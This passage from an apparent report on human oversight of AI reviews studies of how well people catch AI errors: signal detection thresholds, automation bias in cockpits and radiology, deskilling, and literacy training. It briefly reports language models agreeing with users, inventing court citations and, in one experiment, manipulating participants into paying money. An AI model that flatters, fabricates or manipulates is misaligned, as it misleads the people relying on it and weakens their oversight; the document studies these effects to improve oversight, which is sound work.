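An employer might try to raise the catch rate by telling the recruiter to distrust the tool. Signal detection theory, a model of how people decide on uncertain evidence, explains why this also raises the false override rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily she reports one, given the evidence she perceives.

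Suppose that every recommendation causes the recruiter some doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides the tool whenever her doubt passes a threshold. If her manager urges her to be more suspicious, she lowers the threshold and catches more errors, but she also overrides more correct recommendations. To catch more errors without doing so, she needs evidence that better separates wrong recommendations from correct ones.

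The theory measures this separation as d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. The first person gives more correct answers overall, 84% against 74%, but d′ is 2.0 for both. They tell old faces from new ones equally well, and the second person is more willing to say yes.

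The recruiter's d′ is about 1.9. In the simplest version of the model, where doubt follows two normal curves of equal width, she could change in these ways with the 10% tool:

| Recruiter | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 50% | 3% | 77 |
| Urged to be suspicious | 70% | 8.7% | 109 |
| Given better information | 70% | 3% | 57 |

The suspicious recruiter leaves more errors than the tool would alone. With better information, such as a screen that shows the extracted facts next to the CV, she leaves slightly fewer errors than the improved 6% tool does without a reviewer. Whether a particular screen helps this much needs testing. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on AI that extracts information. The information people received beforehand and the design of the display both significantly affected how well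 they detected errors.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the best threshold for overriding a tool. If all mistakes are equally serious, the recruiter should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where e is the tool's error rate. That is 9 times for the 10% tool and 49 times for the 2% tool. An employer that buys a better tool should therefore ask for stronger evidence before each override, unless missed errors are much more serious than wrong overrides. Even with the best threshold, this recruiter would leave about 19 of the better tool's 20 errors uncorrected, so her review would hardly be worth the time.

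The threshold depends on more than instructions. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions shape how overseers interpret what they see. If the recruiter has to justify every override but never a confirmation, she will probably override less often, including when an override is needed.

The system's design can also shift the threshold unintentionally. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI help, although neither their sensitivity nor their overall accuracy differed significantly. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Knowing more about the task was associated with higher sensitivity but didn't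 affect the threshold. If the same holds in hiring, a recruiter's experience wouldn't prevent an interface from shifting her threshold.

AI models that check other models can show a similar shift. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations. Longer accounts of how an assistant had reached its answer raised the most susceptible model's rate of rejecting correct answers from 58% to 96%, but did not make the checkers miss more errors. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described sharply reduced rejections of correct answers, while error detection stayed close to 100%.

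### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires more than one overseer for one type of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

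The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The European Commission's summary refers to "specific" scenarios, so a police force can't decide for itself to skip the check. But these are also areas where a false match can do the most harm, for example by leading to an arrest.

Suppose each of two people has a 50% chance of missing a false match. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of false matches. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40%. Out of 100 false matches, the second person then catches 10 that the first missed, instead of 25.

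Some correlation is likely, because both people look at the same blurred image and perhaps the same similarity score. Hiding each person's answer from the other helps, but it doesn't make a difficult image easier to judge.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a related problem in 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They combined the AI's answer with judgements from people who hadn't seen it. If the first person disagreed with the AI, a second person broke the tie. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. In all 10 datasets, the method still beat giving people AI advice, largely because the AI was usually right and people often ignored good advice.

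A second reviewer also increases false overrides, because either person can block a match. If each wrongly rejects 3% of true matches, independently of the other, together they reject almost 6%. This trade-off is reasonable where acting on a false match is much worse than losing a true one.

### Measuring the overseer

A company can't work out h or f from an override log alone. With the 10% tool, the recruiter overrides 77 of 1,000 recommendations. A colleague who catches only 5% of errors and wrongly overturns 8% of correct recommendations also overrides 77, but leaves 167 errors where the recruiter leaves 77. To tell the two apart, the company must know which recommendations were wrong, and it can find out in two ways.

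**Seeded test cases** are applications with a known right answer that the company mixes into the recruiter's work but doesn't use for real decisions. They must include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, point out that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion. They recommend adding material that is surprising but true.

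The test also needs enough correct recommendations to estimate the false override rate. A set of 100 applications with 20 wrong recommendations gives a rough idea of the catch rate, but contains only 80 correct recommendations. At a false override rate of 3%, the recruiter would overturn two or three of them, too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 6%. With a 50% catch rate, the break-even point would be 2% if the true rate were 1%, and 11% if it were 6%. Several hundred correct recommendations would give a more useful estimate.

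The share of errors in a test can change how well people catch them. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells in the real work were cancerous. Raising the cancerous share from 20% to 50% among the test items that gave feedback reduced misses in the real work. An employer could similarly plant errors to keep recruiters alert. But if it plants many during a test and none afterwards, the test will probably overstate the share of errors that recruiters catch in normal use.

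In a **blind second review**, another qualified recruiter assesses a sample of real applications without seeing the tool's recommendations or the first recruiter's decisions, and a third person settles disagreements. The sample must include recommendations that the first recruiter confirmed, because the missed errors are among them. In the example, 923 confirmed recommendations contain 50 errors, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about five errors.

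Besides the recommendation, decision, time and reasons in its ordinary oversight log, the company should record for every test case or second review:

- the tool's version and what the recruiter saw on her screen
- the known answer, or the blind reviewer's decision and the answer they finally agreed on
- the outcome for the applicant, which shows whether a correction took effect

The company should calculate h and f separately for interviews and rejections. If it samples overrides more heavily than confirmations, it must adjust for that.

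These calculations depend on knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the unbiased true outcome may be difficult or impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. When recruiters judge who would make a good planner, a blind review measures how much they agree rather than whether they are right. Similarly, the company has to choose a standard of fairness before it can count unfair outputs.

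Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare empirical tests of this kind with cheaper checklists, which an employer can pass with oversight that doesn't work. They suggest testing when a checklist doesn't give a clear result, as one option, but it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. The break-even formula adds a reason to test again after every major update, because a recruiter who reduced errors when using the old version may increase them when using a better one.

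## How often people catch AI errors

The previous calculations assumed a recruiter who caught half of the tool's errors and wrongly overturned 3% of its correct recommendations. In several experiments, people did worse on both counts. But the rates vary widely with the task, and some overseers are more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

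Research on automation bias began in aviation. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at set points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge moved into the red. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

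The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka reported in *Automation*, her account of the research for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, although an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted them, and only one student resisted all six.

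These students underestimated the aid. They guessed that its announcements and its instructions were each about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still relied on it too much, and teaching them its true accuracy would have meant telling them that it was better than they thought.

Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped with the many events it announced correctly. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

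Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they would have passed a written test on how to use the system.

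Skitka's team suggested several reasons, including that people prefer to use the least mental effort and tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a computer. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it mainly by attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People with several things to do pay less attention to a task that a machine usually handles well. This saves effort most of the time, but it doesn't work when the machine makes a mistake. People may also look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in. On this account, both experts and beginners are vulnerable.

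### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion in front of them

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
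|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the share of AI errors that people caught. That share more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. All three groups also gave wrong ratings in almost a fifth of cases where the suggestion was right.

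The AI's suggestions were correct for 70% of the 40 test images. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would raise accuracy on such a set only to about 71%, and inexperienced ones would lower it to about 62%.

These figures may not carry over to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experiment also compared readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, rather than readings made with and without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate whatever the AI suggested.

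A smaller study from 2026 compared the same readers with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final test set had 60 cases. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

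Eye-tracking cameras recorded a much smaller change in how the readers looked at the images. When the tool missed the cancer, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the whole drop in detection. The readers probably still looked at most of the image but judged it differently, which fits the idea of looking at something without taking it in.

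The same readers became better at dismissing false alarms. When the tool marked a harmless area, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without AI. The tool displayed a score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Chen's team concluded that vendors should set their tools to miss as few cancers as possible without adding many marks, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

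This design advice is based on which mistakes people can correct. A hiring tool's provider could follow it by making the tool more likely to flag a doubtful rejection than to let it pass.

People who know a subject well find it easier to dismiss an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so these figures are imprecise.

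Someone can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists gave a BI-RADS rating and separately decided how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The misleading estimates significantly reduced the accuracy of the management decisions, but not of the ratings. A recruiter might similarly write "relevant degree" in her notes but still confirm the rejection because the AI score is low.

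### Professionals who ignored good advice

In hiring, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the opposite tendency. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the centre's 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums (for hiring) or how much that applicant had repaid (for lending).

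About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers explained to those who had an AI how it worked, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

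The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but they followed neither closely. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers concluded that these overseers showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

But the generic AI, which was discriminatory, still influenced the professionals. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. People can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still absorb its bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that an overseer protects applicants.

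The Joint Research Centre's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result, but both are consistent with the data. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Incentives may explain part of the outcome. For hiring, the generic AI predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, so professionals paid by results had a reason to prefer the generic AI even though it discriminated. In interviews, some participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer creates the same conflict if it tells recruiters to watch for discrimination but rewards them for something else.

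In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how readily people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). They found no general automation bias among citizens or civil servants. In one experiment, citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made them more careful.

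This is good evidence that people do not defer to computers just because they are computers. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because an official might accept wrong predictions from an algorithm as readily as from an expert.

### Trained tutors and lay people

Employers may hope to catch more AI errors by choosing overseers who know the subject. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. After a short lesson on the difference between praising effort and praising talent, both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning for effort. They did some tasks alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time.

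When the screen showed only the AI's verdict, tutors corrected 34% of its mistakes and lay people about 25%. But tutors also gave a wrong answer in 21% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13% for lay people. Because the AI was usually right, lay people scored slightly higher overall, at 74% against 70%, though both groups scored below the 80% that the AI achieved alone.

Working alone, the tutors were no more accurate than the lay people (70% and 71%), so they had little extra skill at this task. They may have been more confident in their own judgement, which helped only when the AI was wrong. The results therefore don't show that expertise is harmful.

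When people in the experiment couldn't see the AI's verdict, tutors correctly judged 48% of the items it got wrong, and lay people 46%. Many of these items were therefore hard for people too, and seeing the wrong verdict made them harder.

| People | The AI's mistake | Handled correctly without AI | Handled correctly with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Skitka) | Fails to announce an event | 97% | 59% |
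| Mammography readers (AuntMinnie) | Misses a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Mammography readers (AuntMinnie) | Marks a harmless area | 21% | 39% |
| Trained tutors (Chen and colleagues) | Gives a wrong verdict | 48% | 34% |
| Lay people (Chen and colleagues) | Gives a wrong verdict | 46% | 25% |

In four of the five rows, people handled the same kind of case worse with the AI's output than without it. The exception is false alarms in mammography, where readers did so badly alone that even a wrong answer from the AI helped them. An employer that plans its oversight around how well recruiters read CVs alone will therefore probably overestimate how well they correct the tool.

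### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A catch rate covers only the cases where the AI is wrong. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared performance across all cases. It combined 370 results from many experiments, mostly on systems older than generative AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

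In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the work with 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set, but the pattern was the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than roughly 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

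A recruiter deciding whether to use an AI tool needs to compare her work with and without it, and on average the tool improves it. A regulator deciding whether her oversight makes the tool safer needs to compare the recruiter and tool together with the tool alone. If the tool is already more accurate than the recruiter, the average result suggests that her review will make the decisions less accurate.

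The second average is less certain than the first because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. The experiments also differed widely and measured different things, including speed and creative quality, so the averages cannot predict how a particular hiring tool will perform. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models are probably well behind those on sale today. The gap may be wider with the newest models.

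*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analysed seven clinical datasets and found that the gains from combining people and AI depend on people correcting the AI, the AI correcting people, and the two making different mistakes. These gains are harder to achieve when the AI performs very well, a problem the paper calls a "dominance trap".

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people and AI together did better when each handled different parts of the task. The comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. It still suggests an alternative to having the recruiter check every recommendation. The tool could extract facts from the CVs, while she judges whether ten years of deliveries for a family shop are relevant experience.

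### Why people miss the errors

The best-supported explanation for why people miss AI errors is that the errors are rare, which fits the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues. Most experiments on AI advice make errors artificially common. The AI was wrong in 30% of test cases in the mammogram study and in 28 of 60 in the Nottingham study. Tools in normal use probably fail less often, so overseers at work may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. But the participants knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful.

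Workload also contributes, though its role is not straightforward. Competition between tasks is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's account, and Skitka's students had to keep tracking the target while they watched the gauges. But the aid did not noticeably free them for other work. Students who had it watched the gauges less, yet they tracked the target no better than the others and found the session just as difficult.

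There is less direct evidence about time pressure. A recruiter probably can't check a CV in a few seconds, but extra time doesn't help if she spends it reading the AI's argument. In the tutoring study, a written explanation of the AI's verdict raised the tutors' average time per item from about 6 seconds to 10, but their catch rate fell from 34% to 25%.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models' errors are hard to detect because the models present false statements in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. It adds that the models tend to agree with the user, which discourages checking. The paper cites a case in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that an AI had invented.

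*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the claim that generative models increase automation bias as plausible but not directly tested. The tutoring study provides some evidence for it, because written explanations led both groups to follow more wrong verdicts as well as more right ones. The explanations mostly affected how readily people agreed, rather than how well they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

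People also struggle to catch AI errors when they have no independent information. The Joint Research Centre gave the professionals in its experiment the same facts about each applicant that the AI used, so they could improve on the AI's predictions only by interpreting those facts better. In interviews, participants said they could add value by judging an applicant's specific situation and "soft" qualities, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so. A recruiter who sees only a score and the tool's own summary has even less information.

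But having the information is not enough. Skitka's students had instruments in front of them that they knew were accurate. Those without the aid caught nearly everything because they had to watch the instruments.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer's ability to judge cases may decline after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before they started using it and some after.

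The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

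A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

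| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. After the researchers took it away, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's raw figure remained higher than at the start, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each procedure.

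The Norwegian result leaves open the possibility of skill loss, because its margin of error includes a drop of about a fifth in the odds of finding a polyp in either group. The doctors used the AI for between 69 and 312 procedures each, and several years of daily use might have a larger effect. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The evidence therefore supports monitoring skill loss as a risk rather than treating it as an established effect of using AI.

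Both studies concern spotting something on a moving image, which is a different skill from reading CVs. As a simple precaution, an employer could still have its recruiters regularly assess some applications without the tool. The results would show whether their judgement is changing, and the practice may help preserve it.

### When people do catch errors

People catch more AI errors when they can judge a case from evidence that does not come from the AI, and have to use that evidence. In Skitka's experiment, students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events that students with the aid often missed. For hiring, this supports having recruiters judge at least some CVs before seeing the AI's scores.

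Overseers also need to be good at the specific judgement they check. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, and very experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false alarms altogether. The tutors' professional training gave them no such advantage, because it had not made them better at the task. Employers should therefore test how well candidates for the overseer's job assess applications without AI, rather than rely on job titles.

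Feedback may help people learn when to doubt a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. Studies that told participants whether their answers were right showed somewhat better joint performance, although the evidence was tentative. When participants received both AI explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback. For recruiters the problem is lasting, because they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

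Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors also depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability to identify them and on whether the available interventions work. All three factors could be favourable in the Portuguese graduate's case, because her degree is on the CV, a recruiter can look up what it is called in Dutch, and one click moves the application to the interview list.

An applicant with a career break has less protection. Suppose the tool learned to give such people low scores from the company's past decisions, many of which the recruiter made herself. Nothing on the CV contradicts the score, and she is likely to agree with it for the same poor reason, the career break. Even with plenty of time, full authority and long experience, she could confirm nearly every one of these rejections.

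## Training people compared with changing the interface

The literacy duty is based on the assumption that people who know more about AI rely on it more wisely. If so, a recruiter who learns how screening tools work should catch more of their mistakes. An employer or provider could instead change what the tool shows her or when it does so.

Much of the research on AI literacy doesn't test this assumption directly. Some studies compare people's literacy scores with how they use AI, which can't show that literacy caused any difference in use. Others train everyone and then vary the AI's advice, which shows how trained people behave but not what the training changed. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to train some people and not others, and then observe what both groups do with right and wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude,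 so a questionnaire measures it only indirectly.

### People who rate their own literacy highly

A survey of 382 American undergraduates seems to support the literacy duty. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) sorted the students by how they said they used language models for writing. "Strategic" users checked and limited what they took from the AI, while "dependent" users accepted its text with little revision. Each extra point on a seven-point literacy scale was associated with 89% lower odds of being dependent rather than strategic.

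But the two questionnaires overlap. On the literacy scale, students reported whether they could detect errors in AI-generated content, and on the reliance scale, whether they verified facts in AI-generated text. A student who thinks of herself as careful will probably agree with both. Hossain didn't test whether students actually found errors. Only 17 of the 382 students counted as dependent.

The advantage of AI literacy disappeared when researchers compared literacy with performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (also titled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, guessed their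 total score.

Participants using AI solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample without AI, but believed they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21, which explains only about 4% of the variation in overestimation). The other two parts of the literacy scale, critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly related to overestimation.

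An overseer's ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones matters more. Participants did this poorly. Given one right and one wrong answer, the average participant was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No part of the literacy scale predicted this ability or the number of problems people solved, but people with higher literacy scores were more confident overall.

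These figures don't prove that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because participants rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates her score may also overrate her knowledge. AI use doesn't fully explain the overestimation either. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus for accurate guesses, and people overestimated their scores by almost four points both with and without AI. An employer can most safely conclude that a recruiter's confidence in her AI skills is a poor predictor of how many errors she will catch.

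### A short course that made people harder to persuade

A randomised trial can avoid the problem of self-image, because chance decides who gets the training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. One group spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers and chose the responses that human raters would prefer, tasks that correspond to the three main stages of training such a model. The other group watched a video about the history of AI.

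All 274 participants then dealt with an AI that was trying to influence them. It asked them to donate to charity, asked for money for no particular cause or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. The money was imaginary, but the researchers asked them to treat it as real.

The role-play group scored higher on a self-rated literacy scale, with 55.2 points against 51.4. They also had 42% lower odds of complying with the AI's request, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. In the control group, 32.4% of those asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that request, the course would reduce that share to about 22%.

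This is better evidence for training than any correlation, because behaviour changed as well as scores. But the higher scores don't explain the change, since Fan and colleagues found that literacy did not predict whether the AI persuaded someone. The course also included examples of manipulation and had participants produce persuasive messages. Practice with those techniques may have mattered more than general knowledge of AI, although the experiment can't separate their effects.

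The course also made people less likely to follow legitimate requests, such as the one for a charity. Like the recruiter urged to be suspicious, they may have become more willing to resist without getting much better at telling good requests from bad. There were, however, a few signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, the role-play group gave more to the charity and less to the malicious AI than the control group.

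### Doctors who had already taken the course

The 15-minute course may have been too short. Doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 of them diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes.

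Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Nobody had to use the advice, and the doctors also had their usual reference materials. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
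|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The second group's averages include three patients for whom the AI's advice was sound. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors' reasoning score for those patients fell by about 28 points. That is a large drop for doctors who had practised judging AI output and were free to ignore it.

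The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors for comparison. The training may have prevented an even larger drop, or it may have changed nothing.

The size of the bias is also uncertain. Doctors with error-free advice had useful help with all six patients, while the others had it for only three. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect missing help rather than harm from the wrong suggestions. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 60 doctors with and without access to a language model. But all 60 had received AI training, so the trial tested the value of the model, not of the training.

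A regulator should therefore not accept completion of a 20-hour course as proof that an overseer resists bad advice. The trial also does not prove that AI training is useless.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

An interface can require the recruiter to record her own decision before it reveals the tool's score. Designers call such features "cognitive forcing functions" because they make people think before they can accept an answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, summarise earlier experiments in which these features reduced overreliance but often made the system less usable or less popular.

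Deciding first can help only if the person's first judgement is somewhat reliable. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with a language model and could then change their minds. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's direct answer was wrong on one of the four each person received.

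Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. All participants decided first, so there was no comparison group to test whether this step helped. The results do show that recording an answer first won't protect people who know little about the subject, though a recruiter who has hired planners for years is in a better position.

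Participants finished with the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI supported the correct answer during the conversation, so participants had less to do. In most of the other 52, they asked questions that exposed contradictions or combined several pieces of information. When the AI's direct answer was right, participants still ended up wrong about 18% of the time.

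Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the AI, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test did not find a reliable benefit. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. The advantage when the AI was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment is needed to confirm it.

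The hiring tool could show the best argument for interviewing a candidate beside the best argument for rejecting them. This would help the shopkeeper's son, whose ten years of deliveries might appear in the argument for an interview. It would help the Portuguese graduate less if the same tool wrote both arguments, because the tool would overlook her degree in each.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

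Explanations can help people check the AI's reasoning, but an explanation that sounds equally good whether the answer is right or wrong reassures the overseer without helping her tell which it is. The written explanations in the tutoring experiment had this effect. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) review similar findings in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* and note that explanations can increase overreliance by increasing trust.

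An explanation helps if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. A long explanation may make checking harder, because it adds reading without adding evidence, and accepting the answer is still the quickest choice.

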